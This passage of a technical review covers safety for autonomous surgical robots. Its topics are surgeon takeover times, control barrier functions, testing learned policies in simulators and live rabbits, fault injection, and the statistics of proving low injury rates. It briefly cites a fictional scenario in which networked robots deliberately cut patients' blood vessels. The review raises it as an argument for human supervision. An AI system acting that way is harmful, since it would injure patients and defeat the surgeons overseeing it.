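Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) came closer to surgery in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* by turning a da Vinci console into a driving simulator. The 15 participants typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. An alarm sounded after 40 to 60 seconds, three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. In half of the scenarios, the pedestrian had stepped into the road. The drivers took over after an average of 2.7 seconds in runs without a collision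 and 2.82 seconds in runs with one.

How quickly the drivers took over made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Their understanding of the scene may have mattered more. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who answered more questions about their surroundings correctly had fewer collisions, but across all four the relationship was weak and could have been chance. With practice, the drivers understood more of the scene but didn't take over any faster.

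These were drivers avoiding a pedestrian, and a surgeon may need much longer to work out which tube is between the instrument's jaws. Taking control of a robot also adds time. In 20 trials reported in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, an operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to controlling it through a hand controller that transmits force. A surgeon might also have to line up the controllers with instruments the robot has moved.

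Early warning seems to help more than a fast reaction. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. People may also need time to adapt after taking over. Stanford Bio-X describes a test-track experiment with 22 drivers, in which those who took back the wheel after conditions such as the car's speed had changed took time to adjust their steering. A surgeon who takes over a grasper may find the tissue under more tension than expected.

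A monitor that detects a failure after it has begun can't give seven seconds' warning. The robot could give the surgeon that time by pausing before irreversible steps, while both tubes are intact and the instruments hold nothing under strain. But Nagy and Haidegger note that studies of surgical automation rarely test handover, so how long a surgeon needs to take over is still largely a guess.

### Limits that don't wait for an alarm

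The simplest limit that applies whether or not the robot has recognised a problem is a cap on speed. To keep an instrument from travelling more than 2 mm in 0.98 seconds, its speed must stay below about 2 mm/s. At 2 mm/s, a 50 mm movement takes 25 seconds, compared with five seconds at 10 mm/s, so a low cap makes most sense close to fragile tissue.

A limit on force can stop a grasper from pulling harder and harder on tissue that doesn't give way. But the robot needs a good estimate of the force at the tip to apply the limit, and friction in the cables can make measurements at the motors misleading. The right limit also varies, because a force that is harmless on a healthy gallbladder might tear an inflamed one.

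The instrument's shaft can slide in and out, turn, and pivot around the point where it enters the body, but it must also not push sideways against the abdominal wall. The controller therefore allows only combinations of joint movements that keep the entry point still. An arm can also stop because a joint has reached its limit, as happened in the fourth rabbit.

Electrosurgery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, needs an interlock, a switch that blocks the current unless certain conditions hold. Levendovics and colleagues describe some suitable parts already on the da Vinci console, including a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewing position and pedals that switch energy devices on and off. An autonomous robot could require both a pressed pedal and a head in position before any current flows. Scissors could have a similar interlock that locks the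 jaws open until the surgeon approves the cut. This would prevent unapproved cuts, though the surgeon could still wrongly approve a cut.

Engineers can also define regions that the instrument's tip may not enter. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) describes combining these with guidance constraints, which help an instrument follow a planned path. It proposes using control barrier functions to enforce such limits during removal of early tumours from the digestive tract.

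### Deriving a control barrier function

A control barrier function turns a forbidden region into a limit on velocity. Suppose that the instrument tip at position $p$ must stay at least a distance $d$ from a duct, and that $c$ is the nearest point on the duct. Define

$$h(p) = \lVert p - c \rVert - d$$

which is positive outside the forbidden region, zero at its boundary and negative inside. Let $n$ be the direction from the duct to the tip, with length 1, and let $v$ be the tip's velocity. If the duct is still, the distance changes at the rate

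$$\dot h = n \cdot v$$

Stopping the tip only when $h$ reaches zero would be too late, because a real arm needs time to slow down. The barrier condition instead limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$n \cdot v \ge -\alpha\,h(p)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant chosen by the designers. If the condition always holds, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right-hand side never falls below zero, so a tip that starts outside the forbidden region stays outside. When a policy commands a velocity $v$ that breaks the condition, a filter makes the smallest correction that restores it:

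$$v_s = v + \max\left(-n \cdot v - \alpha h,\; 0\right) n$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the policy commands 10 mm/s straight towards the duct. At 8 mm from the boundary, the limit on approach speed is 16 mm/s, so the filter changes nothing. At 2 mm, the limit is 4 mm/s, so the filter reduces the approach speed by 6 mm/s. At the boundary, the tip can only move sideways or away. In the 0.98 seconds before an alarm, a tip that starts 10 mm from the boundary can move at most 8.6 mm towards it, whatever the policy commands.

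If breathing moves the duct with velocity $w$, the condition becomes $n \cdot (v - w) \ge -\alpha h$, so the robot also has to estimate $w$.

A robot can apply many such conditions at once, and computing time need not be an obstacle. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports enforcing 168 of them on a general-purpose arm while computing more than 1,000 commands a second.

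### The needle-insertion test

Empleo and colleagues used the same idea to keep a suturing needle inside a region, so that the robot couldn't pull it violently and tear the wound. Their region was an ellipsoid centred between the points where the needle enters and leaves the tissue. If $D_i$ is the tip's distance from the centre along axis $i$, and $r_i$ is the ellipsoid's half-length along that axis, then

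$$h = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(\frac{D_i}{r_i}\right)^2$$

The limit took effect once the needle tip had entered the ellipsoid. In the test, $h$ never fell below zero, whereas the unfiltered movement would have left the region.

However, the team tested the filter on one recorded path of the needle tip, saved from a run of the policy in the simulator. The filter couldn't run live because the simulator allowed at most one velocity correction a second. In the earlier example, a tip 2 mm from the boundary may move at 4 mm/s, so after a second without a correction it would be 2 mm inside the forbidden region. At 100 corrections a second, which the team says a real dVRK can manage, it would move only 0.04 mm between corrections.

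The guarantee also assumes that the arm follows the corrected velocity closely. The motors' sensors don't measure slack in the cables, so the tip may not be where the controller calculates it to be. Empleo and colleagues suggest allowing for the largest expected error, which widens the safety margin and leaves less room to work. They would keep the limit active when the surgeon has control, so it could also protect the patient during a hurried handover.

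### A boundary around the wrong duct

The barrier condition depends on an accurate value for $c$, the position of the duct. If the camera system's estimate of $c$ is off by up to $e$ millimetres, the robot can still stay at least $d$ from the duct by replacing $d$ with $d + e$ in the condition. This works for small errors in position but not for mistaking one duct for another.

Suppose the main bile duct runs 12 mm from the cystic duct and the robot must stay 5 mm away from the main duct. If the software swaps the two labels, it draws the boundary around the cystic duct. The scissors can then reach the main duct, because there they are 12 mm from the cystic duct and $h$ is 7 mm. The filter leaves the command unchanged, and the proved guarantee still holds, but it protects the wrong duct. Widening the boundary to 17 mm would protect the main duct despite the swap, but it would also stop the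 robot from cutting either duct.

Virtual boundaries are already used in bone surgery, where they have a similar weakness. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, explain that the boundaries work only with accurate registration, the alignment of the robot's coordinates with the patient's anatomy. Current robots typically carry out a plan without checking the registration independently. One automated check failed in more than 6% of cases, and in the team's own study people judged the size of alignment errors better than chance but not reliably enough. Registration would be harder for a gallbladder, which, unlike bone, changes shape whenever an instrument pulls on it.

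Speed caps, force caps and the fixed entry point don't depend on identifying the duct, so they can reduce the damage from a wrong label. However, the robot could still cut the main bile duct while staying within all of these limits.

### Whether a surgeon must keep watching

The robots tested so far still fail often on unfamiliar tissue, so it is easy to argue that a surgeon should supervise them. The disagreement is about what should happen as the robots improve.

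Jones and Bramstedt argue that a surgeon in the loop remains ethically necessary "for now" and must always be able to override the robot. Prokar Dasgupta, a professor of robotic surgery at King's College London, is firmer, saying surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers" (epocrates, *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn’t ready*, 2026). Patients seem to agree. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot performed the surgery.

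Jones and Bramstedt cite a 2023 article by Knake which argues that AI will replace surgeons in decision-making, operating and overseeing recovery. Part of the case for less supervision is that, as robots fail less often, supervision prevents fewer failures but can still cause harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a watching surgeon prevents 80% of the robot's failures but causes harm by intervening needlessly in one of every 1,000 operations that would have gone well. If the robot fails in 50 of 1,000 operations, supervision prevents 40 failures and causes harm in about one operation. If it fails in only one of 1,000, supervision prevents 0.8 failures on average and still causes harm in about one operation. Good enough evidence that the robot rarely fails could therefore change whether a surgeon should supervise it.

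Jones and Bramstedt's two fictional cases show what such evidence might leave out. In one, the robot completes the planned operation but misses a cancer beside the target, and a success rate for the planned task wouldn't count that miss. In the other, networked robots deliberately cut major blood vessels in patients around the world at the same time. Malicious robots are far-fetched, but a faulty software update could also make many robots fail at once, and the old version's record of successes wouldn't reveal the fault. A surgeon at each operating table could stop the robot there.

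That argument assumes that the surgeon is paying attention. Levendovics and colleagues cite research showing that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods and tend to trust automation too much. Even with today's robots, bedside staff often become disengaged during long operations because the surgeon sits apart from them at the console, according to *Should Robot-Assisted Surgery Tolerate or Even Accommodate Less Surgical Dexterity* (2023).

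People may also misjudge their own role in a takeover. In a driving experiment, *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, the automation had to step in during most takeovers, yet most participants thought they were handling the takeover themselves. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels, and novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when and how they intervened. Expert surgeons may still have little experience of noticing when a learned policy is about to fail.

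Skill loss could make supervision less effective over time. Nagy and Haidegger warn that surgeons who rely on automation may lose the skills they need when it fails, especially if it fails rarely, but they don't measure this effect. If they are right, surgeons supervising a more reliable robot would get less practice for the few cases where they have to step in, so hospitals might have to schedule manual operations or simulator training to compensate.

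Better interfaces could address some of these problems. *Attune* (2026) notes that poor ones can overload people who monitor robots and draw their attention to the wrong place. In the driving experiment, a display with a red theme shortened reaction times by an average of 0.42 seconds. Cho and colleagues describe maps that show where in the surgical field the registration is trustworthy, and simulations that preview the robot's movements. A preview seems especially useful before a cut, when the surgeon still has time to check the anatomy.

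Other designs change how much control the surgeon has. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) divides control of a bone drill between robot and surgeon according to the surgeon's visual attention. Its experiment compared this shared control with full robot control and full human control while participants drilled into synthetic bone, with 20 seconds of mental arithmetic as a distraction. Cho and colleagues also describe adjusting the robot's autonomy to its confidence. This would involve the surgeon when the networks disagree. But if the networks all agreed on the wrong duct, the robot would have the most autonomy when the surgeon most needed to intervene.

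## What simulators, animal tissue and live animals can reveal

Before a robot operates on a patient, its makers need to find out whether it detects trouble and responds safely. They can test it on recorded data, in a simulator, on a phantom, on ex vivo tissue and in live animals, usually in that order. Each setting can produce only some kinds of novel situation.

| Setting | Novelty that testers can produce | What is missing |
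|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Unfamiliar images, such as smoke or another hospital's recordings | Any effect of the robot's movements on what happens next |
| Simulator | Anything its designers can model, including sensor faults and moving organs, as often as they like | Tissue behaviour that the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Phantom | Tubes in unusual places, moved targets, faulty instruments | The look and feel of real tissue |
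| Ex vivo tissue | Natural variation in anatomy and texture, plus staged changes such as dye | Bleeding, breathing, reactions of the tissue and later complications |
| Live animal | Bleeding, breathing, living tissue and recovery afterwards | Human anatomy and disease, and rare complications on demand |

The rabbit appendix study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, compared many policy designs on recorded data and in a simulator, then tested the best one on a rabbit cadaver and live rabbits.

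### Thirty-one designs in a simulator

The team recorded surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments instead of a robot. A small sensor unit on each instrument's shaft measured its angle, its depth and the opening of its jaws. In the first version of the unit, the depth readings arrived 349 milliseconds late and the angle readings about 25 milliseconds late. To correct this, the team had a robot arm move an instrument along a known path, measured each delay, and shifted the recordings to match the images. The first training set contained 533 demonstrations by two surgeons on two rabbit cadavers, 74 minutes in total.

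The 31 designs differed in the network that processed the images, how much of it the team retrained, the phase input, the correction for sensor delays, and how many movements the robot made before planning again. The simulator contained two robot arms and six soft organs whose shapes came from a depth camera's recording of a cadaver.

The team tested each design in 16 episodes of 15 seconds and counted how often it lifted the appendix by at least 10 mm, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue. An episode ended and was recorded as a violation if the instrument's shaft moved more than 10 mm from its entry point. This happened when a policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor.

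Counting only violations would have favoured policies that do very little. GR00T-H, the surgical model fine-tuned for comparison, had only two violations in 16 episodes, but it never closed the jaws on the tissue. The team therefore chose the design that most often completed the whole approach without a violation. It did so in 13 of 16 episodes, but this was the best of 31 results, so it was probably partly due to luck.

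### Lower prediction error, more violations

The easiest way to compare policies is by offline error, the average difference between a policy's movements and a person's on demonstrations kept out of training. The table shows five versions of one design. All used the same pretrained image network, DINOv3, but the team retrained a different number of its final blocks in each.

| Blocks retrained | Offline error | Violations in 16 episodes | Complete approaches in 16 episodes |
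|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 (chosen) | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

As the offline error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the violation rate rose from 6% to 69%. A laboratory that chose among these five by offline error would have picked the most dangerous one. Similarly, ResNet-18, an older image network, had a lower offline error (0.145) than DINOv3 without retraining, but it had 14 violations and DINOv3 had one.

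Averaging can hide the errors that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A is off by 0.15 mm at every step, to the left or right at random, and policy B is off by 0.14 mm, always to the left. After 100 steps, the typical drift is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.5\ \text{mm for A}, \qquad 0.14 \times 100 = 14\ \text{mm for B}$$

B has the lower offline error but ends up much further away. A real policy receives new images and may correct its drift, but offline error doesn't measure that ability either.

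Retraining more of the network may also have helped it copy the demonstrations while weakening the general visual features it had already learned. The held-out demonstrations look much like the training ones, so this weakness would barely affect the offline error. In a rollout, the policy's own movements soon lead to less familiar images.

Offline error can also fail to reveal a fault in the recordings. Leaving the sensor delays uncorrected prevented most of the lifts but lowered the offline error from 0.148 to 0.138. The held-out recordings presumably had the same delays, so the policy scored well for reproducing incorrect movements.

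Some choices change the number of violations without changing offline error. The chosen policy carried out three movements before planning again. When the team reduced this to one, violations rose from 3 to 11, although the network was the same.

The five errors differ by only 7%, and all the versions come from one design and one small set of demonstrations, so these results don't prove that lower error makes a policy dangerous. The team notes that earlier research found offline error to be a poor predictor of success. Offline error is still useful for finding a broken training run, but a laboratory needs rollouts to choose between policies that all imitate reasonably well.

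Only the winning design ran on real robot arms, so the simulator's ranking is largely untested, and nobody knows whether the rejected designs would have been as dangerous on real arms as in simulation. In about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver, the winning design had no violations, and the shaft never strayed more than 0.23 mm from the entry point. The same design had three violations in at most four minutes of simulation, so the simulator may overestimate the risk. However, the phase predictor was stuck on the cutting phase for much of the time on the cadaver, so those 18 minutes were not a fair test of the whole task.

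### Simulating soft tissue

Simulators handle rigid objects such as needles fairly well. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *SurgicAI* that earlier surgical simulators often compromised on either realistic images or realistic physics, and that most did not model soft bodies. Their platform simulates a flexible thread passing through holes in a suturing phantom.

The main advantage of such a simulator is exact control. Wu and colleagues count a needle grasp as successful if the jaws touch the needle within 1 mm and 10 degrees of the intended grasp. They can also start the next task with the needle deliberately misplaced in the jaws by up to 1.5 mm and 12 degrees. A laboratory could use such starts to measure how large an error a policy can correct. The same measurement on a real robot would take a person days of careful positioning.

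Soft organs are harder. The usual approach, the finite element method, divides an organ into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under the forces from its neighbours. The designers have to specify the stiffness of the tissue, usually as Young's modulus $E$. For a small pull with force $F$ on a strip of length $L$ and cross-section $A$, the strip lengthens by

$$\Delta L = \frac{F\,L}{A\,E}$$

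The rabbit team used stiffness values from 12 to 30 kilopascals for its organs and did not fit them to the specimen. If a grasper pulls with 0.1 newtons on a strip 50 mm long with a cross-section of 1 cm², the strip lengthens by 4.2 mm at the lowest stiffness and 1.7 mm at the highest. That 2.5 mm difference could determine whether the jaws close on the tissue or beside it. Real tissue also has layers of different stiffness, and it can tear.

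For this reason, the rabbit team used its simulator only to compare designs under the same conditions, not to predict how often they would succeed on an animal. A laboratory could also vary the tissue's stiffness between episodes and reject any policy that works only at one value. This would test the policy on unfamiliar tissue within the model's range, but not on responses the model lacks, such as bleeding.

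### Generated video as a test environment

World models, which some monitors use to detect failures, can also replace a simulator's equations. Researchers hope these models can reproduce the behaviour of soft tissue without anyone specifying its stiffness. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier uses of world models in surgery, generating training data and testing policies, and add a third by having the model itself control the robot. Pretraining on surgical video raised the model's average success rate on four tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%, but they measured this in a conventional simulator.

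*Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025), originally called SurgWorld, generates training data. It turns a starting image and a written instruction into a video, and a second network estimates the instrument movements between frames. From one starting image, it produced videos of a needle being handed over once, twice or three times. The team measured the videos' quality and how useful they were for training policies, but acknowledged that standard quality scores don't fully capture clinical realism. In *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), experts assessed generated surgical videos instead.

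The newer *SurgGenesis* (2026) also follows written instructions. Such models can show a plausible future, but testing a policy requires a model that responds to the policy's exact movements. *SurgCast* (2026) is one of a growing number of models that take actions as input.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* makes the most direct comparison with a real robot. Its world model receives one endoscope image and the policy's next 12 movements, and generates the 12 images that should follow. The policy uses the last image to compute new movements, and the cycle repeats.

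The team trained three policies to two levels each and tested them on four stitching tasks. Every policy made ten attempts per task on a real dVRK, and the world model started from the first image of each attempt. Success rates in the world model and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.72, so the generated results accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones. The correlation was highest for knot tying (0.84) and lowest for passing the needle between instruments (0.47). Each figure is based on only six policy versions.

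Policies succeeded 14 percentage points more often in the generated video than on the robot. A correlation does not reveal such a bias, because it would be perfect even if every generated success rate were exactly 14 points too high. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that was not aligned with it. Less often, a needle fell from a good grasp.

The first version of the model was trained only on recordings of successful attempts, and it overestimated success by 32.5 points. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced the overestimate to 14 points. A world model trained on few failures tends to generate successes, which is dangerous in a safety test.

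The team also tried SRT-H without its wrist cameras on three gallbladder tasks. It succeeded in eight of nine generated trials and seven of nine real ones. This close match is limited evidence of the model's accuracy, because it could not have overestimated a real success rate of 78% by more than 22 points. The gallbladder recordings contained no failed attempts either, so the bias might be much clearer with a worse policy.

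World models have another weakness as tests of novelty. The team attributes the false outcomes to gaps in the training data, and the policies learned from the same stitching recordings as the world model, so when a policy reaches a state that the recordings don't cover, the world model is outside its training data too. The team did feed it hand-made movements that were absent from the gallbladder recordings, but published only example images and didn't compare them with what a real robot would have done. For now, generated video seems useful for discarding weak policies before testing on the robot, but not for showing that a policy is safe in unfamiliar situations.

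### Phantoms and removed tissue

Testing on a phantom adds real instruments, with their friction and slack cables, and testers can rebuild the same scene for every attempt. They can also swap two tubes or move the target during an attempt. But a good result may reflect familiarity with the phantom. The *SurgVIL* policy, for example, picked up needles reliably from a practice pad but hardly ever from pig tissue.

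Ex vivo tissue has wet surfaces and fat, and it varies between animals. Repeated testing is harder, because each tube can be cut only once. The rabbit team rehearsed the cut many times on each cadaver before cutting the tissue.

Even a perfect result on removed tissue leaves several questions unanswered. A clip that closes only part of an artery looks much like a good one when no blood is flowing. Electrosurgery can sear a dead vessel without showing whether the seal would hold against blood pressure. The tissue also stays where the instruments leave it, because there is no breathing to move it. And since no patient or animal recovers afterwards, the test can't reveal a slow leak from a damaged duct that would show up days later.

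### Four live rabbits

For the live experiments, the rabbit team collected new demonstrations by recording surgery on four rabbits. The team kept 849 of the 1,003 recordings (135 minutes) after removing those with sensor problems or unrelated activity. The cutting instrument now used electrosurgery. In most recordings the surgeon pressed the pedal with no current flowing, and divided the appendix only in the last recording for each animal.

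The team trained the chosen design from scratch on these recordings. It had no simulator of live tissue, so it used held-out recordings again for the final check. This time it ignored the average error and set limits in advance on decisions that could injure the animal. For example, the policy had to detect every closing of the jaws, and its rate of falsely activating the current could not exceed 5% (the measured rate was 1.9%). These checks are better targeted than an average, but they still used images from operations performed by a person.

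The policy then operated on four other rabbits in one day. In each animal, the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to select the phase. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix removed under policy control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
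| Electrosurgery activated by the policy | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest deviation at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |
| Starting measurements within the range of the demonstrations | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not reported |

In each of the three completed operations, one rollout went from the approach to the cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth operation, the left arm was in an awkward joint configuration at handover. A joint-limit safeguard stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The simulator scores covered grasping, lifting and cutting but not the handover, where this attempt failed. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, and the team found no visible abnormalities.

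The team believes this was the first time a learned policy had activated electrosurgery in a live animal. Current could flow only if the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. The jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples of current. Because the safeguard required this, the result shows that the safeguard worked but doesn't show that the policy would have waited for closed jaws without it.

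In rabbits 2 and 3, two of the six starting measurements were outside the range of the demonstrations, and the policy still succeeded. This is a small example of a novel situation that needed no alarm. As a simple check, other robots could compare their starting position with the demonstrations before taking control.

The team draws the stronger conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. Pretraining on the cadaver recordings lowered the offline error from 1.413 to 1.221 when only a quarter of the live recordings were available, but made almost no difference when all of them were. Every version passed the same checks on recorded data. But these are all offline measures, and the team's own simulator results show how misleading those can be. Nobody tested the cadaver-trained policy in a live animal, so it might have done better or worse than these comparisons suggest.

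The rabbit study reports two limitations. The surgeon had to supply the phase because the predictor failed, and the live evidence consists of demonstrations from four rabbits and one attempt in each of four others on a single day. The team also reports no deliberately introduced complications, so the three successes are little evidence of what the policy would do if a vessel bled heavily.

### What is known about the Toumai operation

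In December 2025 the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot announced that its Toumai robot had operated autonomously on a live pig. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, citing a company statement, gives the date as 24 December and the pig's weight as 30 kg.

MicroPort MedBot reports in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that the robot performed "bile duct clipping and transection" and completed the operation in a single attempt. The company gives a success rate of 88% for individual steps, with the robot correcting itself as it worked. Like SRT-H, the system has a high-level and a low-level model.

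These are the company's own figures, from a report to investors. In *No Hands on Deck*, an article for a patent firm, Quast notes that no peer-reviewed paper on the experiment had appeared. She also describes the experiment as a gallbladder removal, but the company mentions only clipping and cutting the duct, which would be part of one surgical phase, as in the SRT-H experiment. The duct was presumably the cystic duct, since cutting the main bile duct is the injury surgeons try to avoid.

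The 88% is hard to interpret without the number of steps. It could mean seven successes out of eight, or 15 out of 17. With 17 steps and an 88% chance of success at each, the robot would complete all of them at the first attempt only about 11% of the time, so its corrections would matter a great deal. The company does not say whether any of the failed steps was a cut.

Press reports also disagree on the training data. Quast writes that the model learned from 23,000 recorded surgeries, whereas tech360.tv describes 23,000 video clips, which could come from far fewer operations. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* repeats the claim that the robot carried out "nearly the entire procedure", which doesn't specify what people did. The company's account omits who exposed the duct, whether a surgeon intervened and how the pig fared afterwards.

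The experiment may still be an important advance, since a live pig breathes and bleeds. But CUHK had already reported autonomous clipping of a blood vessel in a live animal, and one successful operation can't show how the robot would handle an unfamiliar one. A paper with the complete video, the number of attempts and a list of interventions would answer most of these questions.

### Injecting faults on purpose

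Tests on a few animals may produce very few problems unless testers cause them deliberately. Fault injection means causing a known problem at a known moment, such as freezing the camera image, and recording what the robot does. The SRT-H tests described in OR Manager (2025), which used blood-like dye and changed starting positions, were a simple form of fault injection.

Those tests measured whether the robot completed its task. A safety test should also measure whether it recognised the change. How the robot should respond depends on what the testers changed.

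| Injected change | Robot stops or asks for help | Robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as dye on the tissue | Unnecessary interruption | Correct, if it completes the task safely |
| Dangerous, such as an artery lying across the duct | Correct, if it stops in time | Missed danger, even if the task happens to succeed |

If testers score only completed tasks, a robot that cuts blindly and succeeds by luck gets full marks, while one that stops before a dangerous cut gets none. Testers should also record when the fault began, when the alarm came, how far the instrument moved in between and what the robot did next. In some runs, they should follow the same steps as in a fault test but introduce no fault, so that they can measure false alarms under the same conditions.

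The rabbit study's simulator comparisons show what fault injection can reveal, although the study wasn't designed to inject faults. With the correct phase, the versions with one and two retrained blocks each had three violations in 16 episodes. When a faulty predictor supplied the phase, the version with one retrained block had eight violations and the version with two had 15. Testing only with the correct phase would have missed this large difference in how the two policies coped with bad information. Neither policy had a monitor, so the comparison shows how much harm a wrong phase can do but not whether a robot could recognise one.

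Each test setting suits different faults. On recorded data, testers can freeze frames or shift a sensor's timing to see whether a monitor raises an alarm. In a simulator, they can let the robot continue after a missed alarm to see how bad the result would be. On ex vivo tissue, they could pump coloured liquid through a vessel to imitate bleeding after a cut. Testing faults in live animals requires more care, but testers could disconnect the electrosurgical current and count how often the policy commands it at the wrong moment, much as the surgeons who operated on rabbits rehearsed with a disconnected pedal.

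Injected faults tend to be easier to detect than natural ones, as Huang and colleagues found with FoMo-FD. Developers can also tune a monitor to the faults on their own list. A separate team could keep some types of fault secret until the final test. This would come closer to measuring how the robot responds to something its makers didn't expect, though the test would still include only problems that somebody had thought of.

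## How much a number of successful trials can prove

SRT-H completed its phase of the operation on all eight gallbladders, but a robot that succeeds only 80% of the time could also complete eight in a row, and would do so in about one test in six. Simple calculations can show which success rates a result rules out, and how many operations it would take to show that a robot injures patients no more often than surgeons do. These calculations assume that future patients resemble the tested cases, which is the hardest part to establish in surgery.

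### Eight of eight and three of four

Let $p$ be the robot's true success rate, and assume that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all succeed is then $p^n$. To find the lowest plausible success rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

If a robot succeeds in eight trials out of eight, its success rate is at least 69% at 95% confidence, because at any lower rate eight straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that fails in three operations out of ten. At the same confidence level, showing a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

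If some attempts fail, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, uses it because its guarantee holds for any number of attempts, however small. The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have the same probability. For three successes in four attempts, the two ends come from

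$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.19, \qquad 1 - p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99$$

The rabbit trial, with three of four operations completed, is consistent with any success rate from about 19% to 99%. The number of attempts is debatable because the policy never got to act in the fourth operation. Excluding that operation gives three successes in three attempts, with a one-sided lower bound of 37% on the success rate. But a hospital would use the whole system, so the fourth attempt should probably count.

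Small tests are also poor at showing which of two policies is better. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which still leaves an 11% chance that the second policy is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real rollouts to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points.

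### Matching surgeons on a rare injury

For a rare harm, the useful number is an upper bound. If the harm has probability $q$ in each operation, the chance of $n$ operations without it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For eight operations without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 37.5%, while the exact bound is 31%.

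The obvious standard for a gallbladder robot is how often surgeons injure the bile duct. *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (de’Angelis, Catena and colleagues, 2021) reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned keyhole operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.28% across 170,059 patients.

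*Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists injury rates from other studies that range from 0.09% to 3.28%. The lowest comes from *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England* (El-Dhuwaib, Slavin and colleagues, 2016), which followed patients for a year and counted only those who needed the duct rebuilt. The highest comes from 183 patients in New Zealand who had already had a procedure to clear stones from the bile duct.

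The table shows how many consecutive operations a robot would have to complete without an injury to bring the upper bound on its injury rate down to each standard.

| Human standard | Injury rate | Operations needed without an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Duct rebuilt within a year, England | 0.09% | 3,328 |
| Major injury, planned operation | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Major injury, emergency operation | 0.3% | 998 |
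| Any bile duct injury, planned operation | 0.4% | 748 |
| Any bile duct injury, emergency operation | 0.8% | 373 |

At 0.3%, a robot needs about 1,000 operations without an injury. If one injury occurs, the number rises to about 1,580.

A robot would have to be much better than surgeons to have a good chance of passing this test. If its true injury rate were 0.3%, the same as the surgeons', it would complete 998 operations without an injury only 5% of the time. At 0.1% it would pass 37% of the time, and at 0.03%, a tenth of the surgeons' rate, 74% of the time. A failed test therefore wouldn't show that the robot was worse than a surgeon.

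The count of successful trials also depends on detecting injuries. De'Angelis and colleagues report that surgeons recognise about 25% of injuries during the operation, though estimates range up to 92%. Suppose a laboratory records only the injuries visible when the operation ends, and these are a quarter of the total. A thousand operations with no recorded injury would then put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of visible injuries, but 1.2% on the rate of all injuries.

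Records should also show what kind of failure occurred, because "four failures" in a surgical robot's log could mean four needless stops or four cut ducts. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

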